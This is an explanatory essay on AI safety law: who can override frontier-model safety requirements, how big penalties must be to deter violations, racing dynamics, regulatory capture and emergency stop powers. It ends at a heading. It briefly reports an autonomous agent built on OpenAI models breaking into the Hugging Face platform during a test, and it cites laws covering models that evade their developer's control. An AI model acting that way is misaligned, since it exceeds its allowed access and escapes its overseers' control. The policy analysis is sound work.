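# Whether AI regulation can prevent political, military or financial objectives from overriding safety requirements

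## What it means to override a safety requirement

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules on how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with privacy, discrimination or copyright. A newer part deals with safety in the narrower sense of preventing serious harm. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such rules since 2024 because they were concerned that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks on its own or escape its developer's control.

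Safety rules burden the people who must follow them. Testing takes weeks, a safeguard can make a model less useful to some customers, and an incident report can embarrass the company that files it. These burdens are tolerable in ordinary times but much harder to accept when a government, an armed force or a company badly wants something that a rule forbids or delays. Whether the rule holds under that pressure depends a good deal on who may grant exceptions, who appoints the regulator, who can go to court and what the court can order.

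### Binding rules, promises and guidance

A safety requirement is a duty meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system, such as a duty to run a test, fit a safeguard, file a report or keep a system out of some use. A rule is binding if someone other than the party it restrains can enforce it. A company's own policy of testing for dangerous abilities is therefore not binding, however faithfully the company follows it, because the company can rewrite the policy and no outsider can hold it to the old version. Government guidance is not binding either, because a developer can decline to use an evaluation method that an agency recommends.

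California's 2025 statute, SB 53, gave some legal force to a kind of company policy that had been voluntary. By 2025 the major developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks, which describe how a company looks for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The state's legislators acknowledged this practice in the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), but also found that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. They therefore required large developers to have a framework and let the state attorney general sue a company that does not follow its own.

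An outsider can now enforce the promises in a developer's framework, but the developer still decides what those promises are. It may loosen the framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Guidance can also become legally binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal document instead, failing to meet the guidance violates state law.

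### Duties on frontier developers in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the main candidate, the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that one of the bill's two authors was still rewriting it. Three states and the European Union have created binding duties, but as of December 2026 only California's and the EU's apply.

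| Law | Main duties on the largest developers | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework and model reports as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; a filed statement of ownership and contacts | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services for the filed statement | 1 January 2027 |
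| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Framework and model reports as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; a filed statement; a yearly independent audit | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency for the filed statement | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model; for models with systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

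The three state laws share most of their wording. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. All three laws center on "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

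SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) sets out its core duties. A large developer's framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer treats an ability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By the day it releases a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. It may not make materially false statements about any of this. The act also protects safety staff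 who report dangers, and requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds an office that can write further reporting rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly adds an audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the developer's models or checks its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) shows that auditors will mostly check companies against standards the companies wrote. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) still treats the three statutes together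 as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

The European rules impose more substantive duties. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, including by simulated attack, and must assess and mitigate the risks it finds. The Act presumes systemic risk once training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's 2026 amendments delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems but left these model rules and the AI Office's powers on their original schedule. Those powers include a form of corrective order, a regulator's legally enforceable instruction to fix a specified safety failure. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers can also choose to sign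 a code of practice that describes ways to comply.

None of the three state laws expressly empowers an official to stop a release because a model is dangerous. Lau and colleagues mention a business leaders' group that wants the federal government to have that power. A New York bill, S10456, would let the state's new office set minimum standards for what developers' frameworks must achieve. The State Senate still listed the bill in committee in June 2026.

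### Overrides, trade-offs and violations

Suppose a frontier developer trains a new model, and its own testers find that it gives serious help with cyberattacks. It can find unknown flaws in common software and write working code to exploit them, for users who could do neither themselves. Suppose also that a statute, stricter than any American state law, forbids the release of such a model until the developer has fitted safeguards and a regulator has confirmed that they work, which will take four months. Investors want the model on sale this quarter. A defence ministry wants it now and without the safeguards, because they would also block the ministry's own operators.

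Overriding a safety requirement means setting it aside for another objective without showing that the safety concern has been resolved. Suppose testers find that a developer's model gives dangerous help. If the developer adds safeguards, repeats the tests, finds that the model no longer gives this help, and gets the regulator's confirmation in two months instead of four, it has met the statute's demands and overridden nothing. If it releases the model this quarter because investors insist, without addressing the testers' finding, it has overridden the requirement, even if an official has given written permission.

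In a legitimate trade-off, by contrast, the people entitled to change a rule do so openly and address the risk at the same time. For instance, legislators might decide that the companies defending hospitals and banks need the new model quickly, and amend the statute so that vetted security firms get it immediately while the general public waits. Restricting access would be their way of addressing the risk. Someone could think that restriction inadequate and still accept that the legislators had made a legitimate trade-off.

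Real cases, such as New York's RAISE Act, are harder to classify. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, which she signed in March 2026. The final text omits the deployment ban. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties and delayed enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

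The amendment that removed the ban was made openly by people entitled to make it, but it is doubtful that they addressed the risk. Vague drafting was a reason to write the ban more precisely, yet they removed it. Defenders of the amendment can reply that published frameworks and prompt incident reports serve part of the same purpose, through duties that a company can understand and a court can apply. That is a fair point about the act as a whole. But nobody seems to have shown that the danger the ban was aimed at had shrunk, so its removal looks more like an override.

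In an ordinary violation, someone breaks a rule without having decided to put another objective first. A developer may miss the 15-day limit because its lawyers misread the definition of an incident, or carelessly submit an incomplete report. The consequences can be serious, but better training or clearer forms would probably prevent a repeat. A company that knowingly ships the cyber-capable model to meet a sales target both violates the requirement and overrides it. Legality is therefore a poor guide to whether an override has occurred, since many violations are not overrides and a government can override a requirement without breaking any law.

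A decision can override a safety requirement and still be right. If the defence ministry's own networks are under attack, an elected government may decide in public to hand over the model at once and accept the danger of a leak. This overrides the requirement because the government has not met the safety concern, even if its decision is right.

### Five routes around a requirement

The simplest way to free an activity from a rule is an exemption, a provision that places an activity or a user outside a law from the start. In the invented case, legislators might have exempted all work for the armed forces when they drafted the statute, years before anyone trained this model. The ministry would then receive the model on the first day, without safeguards. The developer would have broken no law, so the regulator would have no case to open. This counts as an override only if nothing else deals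 with the danger, such as an equally strict testing regime run by the ministry itself.

The European AI Act excludes military and national security uses of AI systems, and all three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer's contract with a federal body also prevails over any duty in the act that strictly conflicts with it, so an agency and its supplier could in principle agree to terms that release the supplier from a duty. New York's act has no such clause.

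Definitions can also create exemptions, though less visibly. Under the state laws, expert-level assistance counts as a catastrophic risk only when it involves chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Helping a human hacker who stays in charge throughout therefore falls outside the definition, even if the attack causes billions of dollars in damage. The developer's framework might still cover such help, but it is debatable whether an attorney general could enforce that part, because the statutes define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act is better on this point because its preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks to consider.

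A waiver is an official's decision to release someone from a rule that applies to them. The defence ministry, citing an emergency, asks the minister responsible for AI to let the developer skip the regulator's confirmation, and the minister agrees. Unlike the drafters of an exemption, the minister has the testers' report and knows the danger. A waiver can therefore be more responsible than an exemption, if the minister must publish reasons and set an expiry date. It can also be more tempting, because a minister can sign a waiver in an afternoon, while amending the statute may take a year. Once the ministry has the model, the investors can also argue that a product fit for the armed forces is fit for everybody.

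None of the three state laws contains a general power to waive safety requirements. California's provision for substitute federal standards resembles a waiver but is not one, because the substitute must be substantially equivalent or stricter. The discretion not to sue is closer to a waiver. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties in each state, so choosing not to sue releases the developer in practice, and the attorney general does not have to sign or explain anything.

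Investors who cannot get an exception may try to change the rule for everyone. They can lobby legislators to repeal the statute, to delay its start until after the launch, or to have a higher level of government displace it. Lawyers in the United States call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor removes only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling also removes stricter ones. A delay of a few months would serve the hypothetical developer as well as a repeal, because a model already on sale when the duty begins is hard to recall, particularly if the company has let customers download the weights. These changes usually happen in public and by proper procedure, so they often look like legitimate trade-offs, and sometimes they are. To tell which they are, one can check whether anyone has said what will contain the danger in the meantime.

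Politicians and companies can also override a safety requirement without changing the statute, by influencing the people who apply it. Regulator independence is the degree to which a regulator can decide without direction from politicians or from the companies it regulates. In the invented case, the prime minister might telephone the head of the agency, or replace her with someone who will confirm the safeguards by Friday. The developer may also have influence, because the agency's staff may depend on it for test results they cannot reproduce and may hope to work there one day. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of its public purpose. Either way, the developer gets its certificate, and to an outsider who checks the file, everyone appears to have met the requirement.

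That makes this route difficult to prove. Lau and colleagues describe New York Times reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Agents of the US Commerce Department had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected chip smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, after the story had become a scandal, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. This order of events is about equally consistent with improper influence and a routine handover between two agencies. Export controls are not quite safety requirements in the sense used here, but the same difficulty applies to them.

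In the last route, which needs no official's help, the developer releases the model this quarter without the regulator's confirmation, waits for the lawsuit and pays the penalty. This makes sense for the company if the expected penalty is smaller than the value of a four-month head start. The decision also depends on whether the regulator can order the model withdrawn, which would take away what the investors wanted, or can only impose a fine, which leaves the model on the market. The defence ministry can use this route too, by promising in its contract to cover whatever the developer has to pay.

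## When breaking a rule costs less than obeying it

A company considering releasing a model without the required tests has to guess what its rivals will do. It reaches customers first if it alone skips the tests, and loses customers to its rivals if it alone runs them. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Two companies and one test

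Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and each can run a costly safety test or skip it. The numbers below are each developer's payoff, counting its revenue, the cost of the test and its own losses if something goes wrong.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A skips** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by testing and 3 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping, whatever B does, so skipping is its dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither manager is reckless and both sincerely wish that everyone tested.

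If each company expects to lose more than 2 by skipping, testing is the better choice whatever its rival does. With an expected penalty of 2.5, for example, skipping brings 5.5 against a rival that tests, while testing brings 6. Against a rival that skips, skipping brings 0.5 and testing brings 2. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, skipping is still better against a rival that tests, but not against one that skips. At 1.5, for instance, one company skips and gets 6.5, while the other tests and gets 2. A fine that is too small can therefore leave the careful company worse off than it would be with no fine, when both companies skip and get 3 each.

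These numbers are invented, and the dilemma depends on how they rank. If accidents hurt the company itself so much that being the only one to skip testing brought 5 instead of 8, each developer would want to test as long as it trusted the other to do so. Publishing test results might then be enough to keep both testing, without any fine. But a company's payoff counts only its own losses, and most of the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered disease would fall on other people.

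### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI takes the whole prize. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 0, the team considers that victory as good as its own, and at 1, as bad as a disaster.

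When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. At any higher level, the team behind would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. With the same lead and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

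Adding teams can also raise the danger, and so can information, because teams that know the race is close cut safety in response. Laws that make developers publish what their models can do could therefore make the race more dangerous. But this result concerns knowledge of capabilities, and those laws also make developers publish their safeguards, which could reassure a rival that it need not cut its own.

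The model's grim results come from its assumptions that there is a single race, that the winner takes everything and that no regulator exists. Real developers release models every few months and share the market, so a company that loses one round can stay in business. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, relaxes some of these assumptions. In its model, developers advance over many rounds. Those that ignore safety advance faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The model is evolutionary because developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful, so good strategies spread without anyone having to calculate the best one.

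When the prize is close, developers' choices depend on how likely a setback is. If it is very likely, they take precautions out of self-interest. If it is very unlikely, skipping the precautions is better for society too, because the benefits arrive sooner. Regulation helps only between these extremes, where developers race even though society would be better off if they didn't. In a 2021 follow-up, the same researchers found that punishing developers outside that range can slow useful innovation, and that rewarding safe developers avoids this problem.

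The setbacks in these models mostly hurt the developer, or developers as a group. If outsiders bear the harm, regulation helps in a wider range of cases, because they may find a risk unacceptable even when a company can tolerate it.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition for deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters someone who cares only about money if

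probability of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation.

Suppose a developer takes in $17 billion a quarter, and releasing a model without the required test raises that by 1%, or $170 million. If the law allows a fine of $1 million a day and the violation lasts 90 days, the fine comes to $90 million. The developer would still be $80 million better off after paying all of it. With a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine falls to $45 million. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the daily fine would have to be about $1.9 million to deter it.

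The 1% is a guess. The true gain could be smaller, because extra revenue is not all profit, or larger, because customers who arrive early may stay for years. A violation can also lead to lawsuits and the loss of customers and staff. The fine of $1 million a day is realistic. It was the maximum in the discussion draft that two House members circulated in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two members kept it in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July.

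Both federal texts apply the maximum fine per violation as well as per day. If omitting the test broke two separate duties, the total would reach $180 million, slightly more than the gain. Even then, the fine would deter the developer only if it thought its chance of paying in full was above 94%.

State legislators have enacted much smaller fines. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after amendments cut the original maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Neither state's maximum depends on the company's size. In Europe, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $17 billion in each quarter of that year, the maximum would be about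 $2 billion.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). For one violation lasting 90 days, the table compares these maximums with the $170 million gain.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine over 90 days | Chance of the full fine needed to outweigh the gain |
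|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | $90 million | No chance is high enough |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $180 million | 94% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $900 million | 19% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $1.8 billion | 9% |
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | 8% |

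On these figures, California's attorney general would have to prove 170 separate violations just to take back the gain. If SB 53 changes a large developer's behaviour, it must do so mainly through publicity, fear of a lawsuit and the company's own lawyers. Those pressures matter, but a developer can discount them when a lot of money is at stake.

The European figure looks far better, but regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The largest fine so far under the EU's data protection law, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's revenue, while the law allowed up to 4%. If the Commission also imposed a quarter of the maximum, the developer in the example would face a fine of about $510 million. That would deter the developer only if it thought the chance of paying was above one in three.

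### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

Developers have written the logic of the two-company game into their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly capable system "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

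If every developer adopted that last condition, none could let its safety standards fall below those of the least careful company. But that company would then set the standard for everybody, since the others would only have to be slightly more careful.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. In it, the company recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, reasoning that they do society little good unless all developers adopt them. Its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The passage does not require Google DeepMind to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to.

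Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to holding back a model that it could not make safe enough. Under a footnote in the 2025 text, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the risk and urge the US government to regulate. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to hold back such models. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful companies paused by themselves, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

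This is a fair description of the bottom row of the game, and also a convenient one for a company that wants to keep selling. It counts in Anthropic's favour that the company has sometimes held itself back when nobody required it to. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the same post he asked for laws that would let the government block unsafe models. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to ask for a penalty that applies to everyone, including itself, because it would gain more from its rivals' restraint than it would lose by its own.

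SB 53 does little to hold a developer to its safety framework once a rival lowers its standards. If the framework allows the developer to lower its own standards in response, doing so is not a breach, and the attorney general has no grounds to sue. A developer whose framework lacks such a clause can add one and act on it immediately, because the act requires it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days but doesn't require it to wait. A company can therefore avoid the penalty by lowering its standards openly instead of quietly breaking its framework. Publishing a justification does expose the company to criticism from customers, journalists and legislators, and the ban on materially false statements should discourage it from falsely claiming that a rival is acting recklessly.

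The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has the same 30-day rule for significant changes. It would also have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements that every large developer's framework must meet, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer responding to a reckless rival could then weaken its framework only as far as that minimum.

### Approval before sale

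Larger fines also have limits. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of paying damages afterwards works poorly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when the company may escape a lawsuit. Both could apply if a model helped someone start an epidemic. Shavell also argued that the case for relying on damages is strongest when companies understand their risks much better than regulators do. That is often true of frontier developers.

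A regulator that can withhold approval does not need fines larger than the gain from breaking a rule, because it can prevent the gain. Companies cannot legally sell a product without approval, and unapproved sales are easy to detect. The best-known example is medicines, since a company in the United States may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it.

Congress built this system in two steps. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could normally start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

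In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. At the time, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Merrell complained to her superiors. She still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States. In 1962 Congress abolished the automatic permission. Since then, companies have needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug and have had to show that it is both safe and effective.

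Some American children were still harmed, because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical research. A rule that covers only sales does not apply to what happens before them. A frontier developer could similarly use a powerful new model internally for months before offering it to anyone.

The closest counterpart in Congress to drug approval is the American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how the bill would work. Before releasing or substantially modifying a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, access to the model and information about its training and tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help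 with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, much as a drug company could before 1962.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

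### Orders to stop a model

Most of the federal proposals would let developers release models without permission and let the government step in afterwards. On 19 November 2026, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published only an outline, which combines civil penalties with emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The same day Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, published a summary of her revised version. Lau and colleagues report that the revision would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. She had not released the revised text by 26 November, so the July bill remains the best guide to how a stop order might work.

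Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close, and then issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement. The developer could demand a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order. The Secretary would have to decide within another 30 days and would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings.

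Courts could suspend a provisional order only on a constitutional claim. A federal court in Washington could review a final order, which would stay in force during the review unless the court decided otherwise. The power extends to training and to use inside the company, so it would close the gap that Merrell exploited. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

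Defying an order carries much harsher penalties than missing a report. Besides the fine of $10 million a day, they include up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs someone else to. Executives could still go to prison even if a government customer promised to cover the developer's fines.

An order could also be corrective, since it would have to describe any fix that would end the danger, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer had met its conditions. The bill is weaker on less urgent failures. An outside evaluator would recommend corrections to the largest developers. A developer would then have to describe in writing within 14 days what it had done or planned to do, and the evaluator would give an opinion on whether that was enough. These provisions do not themselves require the developer to follow the recommendations.

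That leaves a wide gap between daily fines and emergency powers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident involve no actual harm, so officials would learn of many dangers early. But to stop a model, the Secretary must find a present or impending catastrophic risk, with the same injury and damage thresholds as in the state laws. In the worked example, where a developer skips a test to gain $170 million, the Secretary might have no evidence of such a risk because nobody ran the test.

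The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but only if the incident occurs outside structured testing and involves a system offered to other people. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast points out, that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

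A California state report of 16 November also recommended that officials be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order. The legislature would have to pass a law to create this power.

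Under all these stop powers, a model stays on sale until officials act, whereas a prior approval rule makes the developer wait for their approval before selling it. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff or under pressure to let a product through, because it is then more likely to do nothing.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of the FDA have argued for decades that its caution kills patients who are waiting for useful drugs to be approved. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs entering the American market had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that the law had cost patients more than it had saved them. His critics replied that many of the missing drugs would have been useless and that the decline had begun before the law.

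Later evidence partly supports the critics of delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. These figures show that unnecessary delay does harm, but not that patients would be better off without approval, since the FDA was still reviewing every drug.

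The objection also applies to AI. A model held back for two months cannot help a hospital find flaws in its software or a laboratory search for a drug in the meantime. The objection is in one respect stronger for AI than for medicine, because the FDA relies on clinical trials, which researchers have refined over many decades, while no test can yet establish that a general-purpose model lacks a dangerous ability. If a review catches few dangerous models, it delays these benefits and adds little safety.

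The people who take a risky drug are mostly patients who hope to benefit from it, whereas a catastrophe caused by a model would also harm people who never used it. The possible harm is also far larger. Suppose a review delays a model at a cost to society of $500 million. If the worst the model could do were $1 billion in damage, the review would need at least an even chance of preventing that damage to justify the delay. Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. To justify the same delay, the review would need only a 1 in 32,000 chance of preventing a pandemic on that scale. People who disagree about prior approval for AI often disagree mainly about whether such a pandemic is a serious possibility, and less about the value of speed.

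A legislature can reduce losses from delay by requiring approval only for the most capable models, or by letting vetted hospitals and security firms use a model during the review. It can also set a deadline for the review, but deadlines carry their own risks. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their data. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can still refuse approval, but under the American AI Security Act, a model could go on sale if the NSA didn't finish its review in time.

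## Regulators that depend on the companies they regulate

Even a regulator that can withhold approval gets most of its evidence from the company that wants the approval. Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because she had the training to see that Merrell's evidence was insufficient. Officials reviewing a frontier model may have to ask its developer which tests to run and what the results mean. If they also hope to work for the developer, or have come to share its view of the risks, they may approve a dangerous model without anyone telling them to.

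### How capture happens

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of its public purpose, can happen without bribery. Money can influence a regulator legally, through donations to the politicians who control its budget or through shares that its officials own in the companies they oversee.

The prospect of a job can influence officials too, and the effect seems to depend on whether future employers reward leniency or skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and found that those who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had often been tougher than their colleagues. Such firms may want lawyers who have shown they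 can build a strong case.

A regulator can also come to depend on a company's information and expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for advice to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel points out that public agencies struggle to match private salaries. Borrowing staff from industry creates the same conflict of interest over future jobs.

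A shared outlook is the hardest influence to detect. Officials and engineers who studied at the same universities and admire the same people may see a problem in the same way. An official who has absorbed the industry's assumptions can neglect the public while acting in good faith.

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture. It concluded that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because governments can do things that companies cannot do for themselves, such as keeping competitors out of a market. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and the money goes to four companies. Each company gains $50 million a year and can afford lobbyists, while households have little reason to fight over $2. Politicians need votes and money, so they tend to give the companies what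 they want.

Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that protect established companies, but his reasoning also applies to weakening a safety rule. A safeguard might cost one developer $50 million while slightly reducing everyone's risk of catastrophe. The developer therefore has a much stronger reason to hire lobbyists than any one member of the public does.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss replied to this tradition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), arguing that scholars and journalists diagnosed capture far too easily, often just because an industry liked a policy. They thought that a diagnosis of capture must establish what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused the change.

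Carpenter and Moss also called capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if regulation still does some good despite the industry's influence. They thought weak capture was much more common, which makes repairing regulation a better response than abolishing it. Contributors to their book describe ways to limit capture, such as paying consumer advocates to argue before insurance regulators.

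*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that groups other than AI companies might also capture a central AI regulator, because AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. These groups could press the regulator to protect them from competition in the name of safety. This is a serious objection to an agency with authority over every use of AI. It has less force against an office concerned only with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, since lawyers, for example, would gain little from stricter tests for biological weapons.

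### Capture in AI policy

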